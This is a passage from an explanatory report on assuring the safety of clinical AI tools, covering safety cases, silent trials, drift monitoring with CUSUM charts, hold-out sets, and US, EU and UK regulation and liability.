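Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, discussed AMLAS with two manufacturers, one of software that reads mammograms and one of software that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both mostly judged safety by accuracy figures. The second company wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death. Laher and colleagues warn that such figures need to be explicitly linked to patient outcomes and may not suit every type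 of patient.

A small review concludes that AMLAS would be suitable for healthcare if extra guidance were added. AMLAS doesn't explicitly involve the hospital in deployment, and it doesn't cover monitoring and changing a model afterwards in enough detail. The review was not independent, since its authors included one of the developers of AMLAS and employees of two health-technology companies.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a dilemma for any safety case that depends on a clinician's final decision. The software adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, but their decision is no longer a safeguard if they accept its advice blindly. This argument seems too strict for an alert, which can help by directing attention. A nurse who examines 170 flagged patients carefully will probably find more sepsis than one who has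 to divide the same time among 1,000. The dilemma is more serious for software that recommends a treatment, because checking a dose can take as much thought as choosing one.

### A safety analysis of the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They consulted experts and the literature to define four unsafe decisions, then looked for them at 984,269 points in past intensive care records.

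| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

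Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions in total, and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. It did better than clinicians on three of the four hazards, and there was no significant difference on the other, the third in the table. The researchers retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, on a scale they chose by trial and error. The retrained version recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions.

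Festor and colleagues emphasise that this is 12% fewer than the clinicians' total. But it is only about 6% fewer than the original model's, and it leaves almost 19,000 recommendations that the researchers had defined as unsafe. A penalty only discourages such recommendations, whereas a fixed rule could have blocked all of them, because the software already has the measurements and doses that define them.

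Some of the "unsafe" decisions may have been right. When clinicians make a choice more than half the time, they may have reasons that the records don't show. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors sometimes tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the data probably included some dying patients. Some patients with bleeding around the brain also need unusually high blood pressure.

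The comparison used the records the model was trained on, so it doesn't meet AMLAS's own standard of verification on unseen data. It also didn't test whether patients would have done better or how clinicians would respond to the advice, and it left out the data and deployment stages.

Tests on records can also miss hazards that the records don't show. Habli and colleagues point out that patients lose some fluid that no machine records, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor can see already has too much. They also worry about sudden changes in vasopressor doses, because the software doesn't use a patient's earlier states. The four unsafe decisions don't include such changes.

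### England's two safety standards

In England, health organisations and their suppliers are already supposed to do much of this work. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Makers must manage clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. These documents include a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*.

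A maker can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own under DCB0160. For example, the maker of the sepsis alert would have to address missed cases in general, while the hospital would have to ask whether its night staff can respond to the alerts and what they will do if the laboratory link fails.

The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Health organisations must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow binding standards, including for suppliers, and NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers. Participants in its focus groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory but said they cover AI poorly. According to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page, a public consultation was due to close on 11 September 2026. It asked,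 among other things, whether NHS England should extend its guidance to AI.

Many organisations don't follow the existing standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The replies covered 14,747 uses of digital tools of all kinds, not just AI. Where organisations reported on safety documents, 17.3% of the tools had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither.

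If a document is missing, the hospital can't show it has considered the tool's risks, though the tool isn't necessarily dangerous. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, from August 2026, describes a follow-up analysis by the same researchers. Organisations had an average of about one full-time safety officer each, often someone with other duties, while the average organisation in the earlier study used 83 digital tools. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

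### Looking for errors in an algorithmic audit

A safety case depends on good evidence about how the model fails, and an audit is one way to collect it. Liu and colleagues adapt a general method with five steps: define the tool's purpose and possible harms, map the parts of the system, collect documents, test the tool, and decide what to change.

In the testing step, auditors of the sepsis alert would read the 20 missed cases to see what they have in common, and they would compare accuracy between groups of patients. They would also try to make the model fail, for example by deleting a blood result or entering it in the wrong units.

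Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way. For example, skin-cancer software that relies on a surgeon's ink marks may correctly identify a marked melanoma but miss the next unmarked one. For a sepsis model, auditors should check whether the score rises only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, as it often did with the original Epic Sepsis Model.

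Makers and hospitals can both audit a tool. If the audit finds a problem, the maker can retrain the model, while the hospital, which usually can't, can choose a different threshold, restrict the alert to certain wards or stop using it for a group in which it works badly.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients while clinicians can't see its output, so failures can be found before they affect care. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients.

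A silent trial should check more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends recording whether data are missing or late, how accuracy differs between groups, and how often the model is used on patients it wasn't designed for. For the sepsis alert, the hospital would also count alerts per shift, since staff may be able to handle 170 alerts over a month but not over a weekend.

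In a silent trial, nobody sees the model's predictions, so they can't change patients' care. If staff did see them, a warning that helped prevent the predicted event could be counted as a false alarm. The hospital can also measure how staff work without the alert, including how many cases they catch that the model misses.

But a silent trial can't reveal over-reliance, because staff don't see the predictions. In the sepsis example, the trial would show that the model flags 80 of the 100 cases and that staff already catch 10 of the other 20. The hospital might conclude that staff with the alert will catch 90. If the lack of an alert reassures them and they catch only 4 of the 20, the total will be 84. That is still more than the 70 they catch without the alert, but they would miss 6 patients they would have recognised before.

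Results for small groups are also uncertain. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a silent trial with 10,000 patients will include only about 50 people from that group who have sepsis. A measured sensitivity of 80% would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 67% to 89%.

Hospitals have little official help designing these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers have no formal guidance, use different terms for the trials and describe them inconsistently.

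### Small live studies

The next step is to let a few clinicians see the output under close supervision. The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline sets out what researchers should report from such early studies, including how people used the tool and what went wrong. Following it makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make the tool safe.

In a live study of the sepsis alert, a senior nurse could review every unflagged patient each day and step in if the ward team had missed something. The researchers would record how often staff ignored alerts, how quickly they treated flagged patients and whether they became slower to recognise the cases that the model missed.

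The study would need many patients to detect even a large effect of this kind, because only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis that the model misses. Suppose the alert reduced the share of these patients that staff catch from 50% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the study would need about 36 of them with the alert and 36 without it, which means roughly 1,800 patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 19,000 in each. Staff who know that a senior nurse is checking their work may also be more careful than usual.

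Live studies can still reveal problems that no silent trial would, such as doctors using the LLM system less over time in the Israeli emergency department. Interviews and observation can also reveal hazards before there are enough cases to count, such as a nurse thinking that a blank screen means the patient has been checked.

### Which method finds which harm?

Hazard analysis can list all four hazards in the log, but it can't measure any of them. The tests differ in what they can add:

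| Hazard | Audit on past records | Silent trial | Small live study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of an alert reassures staff | Counts missed cases only | Also shows how staff treat them without the alert | Can detect a large effect |
| False alarms cause fatigue | Estimates the number of alarms | Counts alarms per shift | Shows early responses, but may end before fatigue sets in |
| Worse accuracy in one group | Can find it if the labels are sound | Can find it in current patients | Usually too small |
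| Data feed fails | Only if auditors remove data deliberately | Finds failures that happen during the trial | Shows whether staff notice |

Every test in the table can miss harms that develop slowly. A study of a few weeks won't show whether staff are gradually losing the ability to recognise sepsis unaided. *Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Macrae, 2019) explains that a tool that gives no answer when it is unsure fails safely only if the clinician who takes over still knows how to do the task. The log's plan to return to a paper checklist could fail for the same reason unless staff practise using it.

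None of these methods can show whether patients do better overall. The 2025 paper *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to study a model's behaviour without affecting care, but treats randomised trials as the main test of benefit.

### Can safety cases give false confidence?

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this mistake, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

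A hospital team that wants to launch the sepsis alert, for example, could cite its 80% sensitivity, its successful silent trial and a policy requiring nurses to continue routine checks. All of this would be accurate, but none of it would show that nurses follow the policy once they have the alert.

One reply is to record in the safety case what would prove it wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example safety case for an AI coding agent that lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could fail. A defeater for the sepsis alert might be that nurses skip checks on unflagged patients during busy shifts. The team would then have to look for evidence of skipped checks before relying on the policy.

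Macrae proposes that makers publish detailed safety cases before anyone uses their tools on patients, so that outsiders can find the gaps. Habli and colleagues accept that a fixed document becomes outdated as software and hospitals change, and want teams to update it with evidence from practice. These are reasonable answers to Leveson's objection, but they require time and independent reviewers. An NHS organisation with one safety officer for dozens of tools may be able to do little more than fill in the documents.

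There is very little direct evidence that any of these methods reduces injuries. NHS England credits its standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, but it gives no figures for harm prevented. A comparison of tools with and without safety cases would be hard to interpret, because hospitals that complete them may also be better run. The study of the AI Clinician found fewer unsafe recommendations, but it used only past records.

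Silent trials have somewhat better support, because before doctors could act on the model in the kidney study, the trial showed that it had become useless. But nobody knows how many infants the model would have harmed, or how soon doctors would have noticed the problem without the trial.

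## How is harm detected and corrected once a tool is in use?

Tests before launch can't show that a tool will still work a year later, so someone has to keep checking it. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) recommend this continued monitoring on behalf of five radiology societies, and see a greater need for it where software acts alone or continues to learn.

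### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A broken laboratory link, a new scanner, a new batch of test chemicals | A change in the disease that leaves the data looking normal |
| Alert rate | A sudden fault, or more alerts than staff can handle | Alerts for the wrong patients at the usual rate |
| Calibration | Predicted risks that have become too high or too low | How staff respond to the predictions |
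| Accuracy by patient group | A failure that a good average conceals | Changes in small groups, which have few cases |
| Override rate | A change in how staff respond | Whether the staff or the tool was right |
| Unaided performance | Lost skill or effort | Faults in the tool itself |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients are doing better or worse | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |

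A hospital can check input data and alert rates immediately, but outcomes take longer to arrive. *Validation is not enough* followed four systems at one healthcare organisation, where outcomes typically took between a day and eight weeks.

Calibration also worsened before ranking did. One of the four models predicted whether a patient might soon need intensive care. In its first six months of use, its ranking, measured by AUC, slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means predicted risks are too extreme.

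Someone also has to look for missed cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software has called normal. If 20 in 10,000 of these X-rays show disease, a sample of 500 will contain about one diseased case. Such an audit would quickly find a gross failure but not a small rise in missed disease.

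### How a drift detector works

A drift detector has to distinguish a real change from random variation. One common method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations until the total crosses a control limit.

Suppose the sepsis alert from earlier sections goes off 34 times a week, and 18 of these alerts are normally false. Each week, the hospital counts the false alarms, subtracts the usual 18 and another 2 to allow for chance, and adds the result to the running total. The total never goes below zero:

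new total = max(0, old total + false alarms − 20)

The hospital investigates if the total exceeds a control limit of 10.

| Week | False alarms | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | +3 | 5 |
| 5 | 21 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | +4 | 10 |
| 7 | 23 | +3 | 13 (limit crossed) |

A single week is weak evidence that the tool has changed, since an unchanged tool would produce 24 or more false alarms in about 3% of weeks. But in weeks 3 to 7 only 57 of 170 alerts were true, a positive predictive value of 34%, down from 47%. With these settings, an unchanged tool would cross the limit less than once in ten years on average. A lower limit would catch real problems sooner but cause more needless investigations.

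Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, use a computer to set the limit for raising an alarm. They simulate many series of outcomes for a model that hasn't changed, then set the limit so that only a chosen share of the series (10% in their simulations) ever cross it. When they applied the method to records from a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic.

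An alarm doesn't show what caused it. In the sepsis example, the model may have deteriorated, sepsis may have become rarer, or blood results may be arriving late.

### Failures caught at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email and control charts showed that two of them had stopped running.

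One of these algorithms maps nerve pathways in the brain. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules. The other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving scans after a change in the computer systems. The clinic withdrew it because a suitable alternative was already in use.

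A third problem took longer to find. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and each crash looked like an isolated case. An annual review traced the crashes to large, thinly sliced images, many of them from new scanners. Without the algorithm's output, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19. The clinic stopped sending such images to the algorithm and developed a new model.

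Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves. But these checks caught missing results, which are much easier to detect than results that are wrong but plausible.

### Why override rates are ambiguous

A fall in the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject, may mean that the tool has improved or that clinicians are checking it less. In this example, the rate falls from 47% to 33% in both cases:

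| | False alarms overridden | True alerts overridden | Override rate | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 of 90 | 8 of 80 | 47% | 18 |
| Better tool, same checking | 32 of 40 | 8 of 80 | 33% | 8 |
| Same tool, less checking | 50 of 90 | 6 of 80 | 33% | 40 |

A rise in the override rate could mean that the tool has got worse, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the same notifications keep appearing. In *Validation is not enough*, override rates had no clear link with worsening calibration in either of the two systems that recorded them. To interpret the rate, a hospital needs experts to review a random sample of both accepted and rejected alerts.

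### When the tool changes the outcomes

The hardest problem is that a successful warning can look like a false alarm, because treatment prevents the predicted event. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest method to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the tool's own success had already lowered its measured positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios.

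One alternative is to monitor only untreated patients. The 2022 paper shows that this can work if the records contain the reasons for treatment, or if any bias from missing reasons stays constant. But it can be slow when clinicians rely heavily on the tool. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the true risks then changed most among these patients. Few of them remained untreated, so detection took much longer. In a second simulation, where the changes also affected low-risk patients, the clinicians' trust made little difference to detection time.

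A hospital can avoid relying on such assumptions by creating a comparison that the tool has not influenced.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving a random group of patients, the hold-out set, the best usual care without a risk score, and retraining the model only on that group. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors offer aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a model retrained on all these women would underestimate their risk without aspirin.

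A larger hold-out set produces a better model but leaves more women without a score. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost of this approach grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost.

The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that doctors should not go without useful information about a patient to benefit future patients, especially without the patient's consent. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that without a hold-out set the model may become inaccurate for everyone. Patients in the hold-out set can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. Using only volunteers would respect people's choices better, but volunteers tend to differ from other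 patients, so the retrained model could be less accurate.

The reply is convincing for a tool whose benefit is uncertain, but much weaker for one that trials have shown to save lives. Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable where it could directly harm patients, even if those patients volunteer.

Researchers at the University of California have already built software that randomly withholds alerts inside the record system, as described in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*. UCLA Health used it for three months to evaluate an alert against needless repeats of a blood-sugar test. The alert sharply reduced repeat orders, so the hospital switched it on for everyone. Few people would object to withholding that alert. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden alert at Vanderbilt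 that randomises patients in a study of whether a risk model speeds up the diagnosis of autoimmune disease.

**Keeping some units without the tool.** *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that comparing outcomes before and after a launch can't separate the tool's effect from other trends. Comparing units with and without the tool over the same months can, if there are enough units and the hospital chooses at random which ones get it. The objection is that care then depends on where a patient is treated, which Chislett and colleagues call a postcode lottery. They reply that patients within each unit receive the same standard of care and that doctors still use all the information they have. Introducing the tool to units in random order would also make the inequality temporary.

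Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons among real baggage scans to test staff. A hospital could similarly add old scans whose diagnoses have been confirmed to a radiologist's daily work. The tool can't influence these diagnoses because they are already known. Including scans that the tool gets wrong would also let the hospital measure over-reliance directly.

The objection to testing staff with old cases is that it deceives them and takes time away from real patients. The hospital could tell staff in advance that test cases will appear, identify each one as soon as they have answered, keep it out of patients' records and never use the results to discipline anyone. The lost time is harder to justify in an overloaded department, so the number of cases would have to be small. Old cases also can't show whether today's patients differ from earlier ones.

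### Repair, retraining or withdrawal

*High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspend a tool when safety is threatened, and retrain it only after investigating the cause of the problem. If the laboratory link is broken, for example, retraining on incomplete data could make the problem worse.

Sometimes the alert needs to change rather than the model. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes how NYU Langone Health ran a randomized comparison of two versions of a flu-vaccination reminder. New wording made little difference, so the team removed the dismissal button and stopped the reminder from appearing in areas where doctors perform procedures. Reminders fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, with no reduction in vaccination orders.

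Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities but leaves its ranking of patients unchanged. One common method is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Analysts can recalibrate a model by multiplying the log-odds of each predicted risk by a number b and adding a number a, with both chosen to fit recent outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 0.7, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 73% and one of 10% becomes 18%. Recalibration needs less data than retraining, but it can't fix a model that now ranks the wrong patients highest.

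Retraining can correct the ranking by learning new relationships from recent patients, but it can also delay monitoring alarms. In the 2022 simulations, retraining after a large change delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a small change, the retrained model often recovered before the chart detected anything, which is a good reason for a late alarm. However, those simulations retrained the model on suitable data, not on outcomes the tool had altered.

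*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the pre-launch tests after any such change. The hospital also needs a record of each version so that it can return to the old one if the update fails.

### Who can change or stop the tool?

A hospital can usually switch off a tool or change its threshold, but only the maker can alter the model of a commercial product. If the product is a medical device, a change to the model may also need a regulator's approval. A predetermined change control plan avoids a new application for each update by setting out in advance what the maker may change, how it will retrain the model and how it will test the result.

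For example, the plan for the sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on new adult patients if sensitivity stays at 80% or above and no patient group falls below 75%. The plan would not cover using the alert for children. These limits are reliable only if the data behind them are. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worry that letting makers update models without fresh approval could hide errors caused by retraining on altered outcomes.

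The hospital also needs someone with clear authority to stop a tool at any hour. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a report from ASTP, the US government's health-technology office, describes a 2024 survey in which 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may assume that another will act.

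Better incident reports would help the people who make these decisions. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* calls for local and national procedures to find patterns in AI errors, but describes incident reports alone as insufficient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that records often do not link problems to software updates. The record system could automatically attach to each report the software version, the output displayed and the clinician's response. Investigators could then see when a clinician had accepted a wrong suggestion, although someone would still have to file the report.

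### How many hospitals monitor their tools?

In the same survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and about 58% did so for all or most. Only about half the invited hospitals responded. The question also didn't distinguish a single check from continuous monitoring, so the share that would notice gradual drift is probably lower.

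| Hospitals using predictive AI | Evaluate or monitor all or most models after launch |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 47% |
| Other hospitals | 61% |
| Independent | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |

The main requirement is probably staff time. If an expert needs 15 minutes to review a case, reviewing 50 cases a month takes 12.5 hours per tool. For ten tools, that is 125 hours a month, or most of a full-time job.

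Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect problems quickly. The CUSUM chart above crossed its limit about 170 alerts, or five weeks, after the change. A hospital with a tenth as many alerts would need about a year to collect the same evidence. It could still easily check for missing data and for tools that have stopped running, but to check accuracy it would have to pool results with other hospitals or rely on the maker. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes a shared monitoring service but tests it only in simulation.

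## What do regulators and courts require, and of whom?

Few hospitals have the staff to check every tool they use, so patients also depend on the legal duties of others. Device regulators deal mainly with manufacturers. Hospitals have separate duties, such as avoiding discrimination, and after an injury, courts decide whether a clinician acted reasonably.

### Four tests in US law

In the US, the maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For most AI devices, the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that passes four tests. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must:

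1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first test rules out software that reads mammograms, colonoscopy video or ECGs. Whether risk scores and LLM assistants pass depends mainly on the other three tests, especially the fourth. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth test by telling clinicians in plain language what the tool is for, what data it uses, how they developed it and how well it did in testing. The tool should also point out missing patient information.

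The fourth test concerns what the maker intends clinicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it doesn't routinely ask for evidence that clinicians review the advice.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance is non-binding, but it shows which tools the agency intends to regulate.

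The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third test. But "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software passes in every other respect, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means it will not enforce the device rules. The software legally remains a device, so the FDA could change its mind without a new law. The guidance gives pairs of examples:

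| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
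| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury |

Another example is software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and gives only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An LLM assistant could fit this description. The National Law Review points out that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the software makes that judgement itself, a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence will look like a case with only one reasonable answer.

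The revision also moved the FDA's discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias from the third test, where it was in the 2022 version, to the fourth. A tool for urgent decisions fails the fourth test because a health professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent.

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changes. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues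 that the FDA has widened the exemption by removing urgency and automation from the third test.

That last argument is weak, because software has to pass all four tests and the same two factors now count under the fourth. The guidance still lists sepsis and stroke alarms as devices. The rules have loosened instead for tools that give a single recommendation when the decision is not urgent.

### Transparency and discrimination

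Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, makers of federally certified record software have had to give US hospitals 31 facts about each predictive tool in it, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They have also had to manage the tool's risks. Both duties end on 28 December 2026 under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from ONC, the federal health-technology office previously called ASTP.

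ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the main readers of this information were the hospital committees that choose and check tools. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure includes savings from many changes unrelated to AI.

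The FDA exempts some tools partly because their makers describe them to clinicians. ONC's first argument for dropping a similar description, that clinicians didn't read it, weakens the case for that exemption. A maker that wants the exemption still has to provide a description, but no regulator checks it before the tool goes on sale. Hospitals can use their contracts to ask for the 31 facts, though small hospitals probably have less power to insist.

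The non-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals and clinicians that receive federal money. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty would have covered the cost-based algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because its inputs included age and sex. But race was not an input, so someone would still have had to compare results for Black and White patients to find the racial bias.

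### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law has no exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

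These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed changing device law so that the high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Hospital staff may need much of that time to prepare. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 staff at one Romanian centre, found that 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act and 67.9% with the EU's data-protection law. Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it, since flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their AI training.

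Britain's device rules, which date from 2002 and derive from older EU law, put many decision-support tools in the lowest risk class, in which makers certify their own products. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, plans to move many of these tools into higher classes that require independent assessment. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which it and makers test how to assess new products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission, which is due to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare in 2026. NHS organisations and their suppliers are also subject to the safety standards described earlier.

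### Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

A patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable doctor would have done, and so caused the injury. A doctor can therefore be blamed for following wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

Injured patients can also sue the maker. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that in Europe, clinicians' liability depends on fault but liability for defective equipment does not. A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the UK, it is unclear whether standalone software counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is partly why the Medical Protection Society fears that clinicians could bear all the liability.

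Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers use mock jurors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes one such study, which NEJM AI published in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study's design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, whether it had detected the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

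| Missed brain bleed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when AI had detected the cancer. They therefore judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct flag. Making the same mistake as the AI helped the radiologist's defence slightly at most, unless participants knew the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. That would be understandable, since a needless scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed.

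How a radiologist uses AI also affects whether jurors blame them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed, which AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading reduced blame without preventing harm. It also uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

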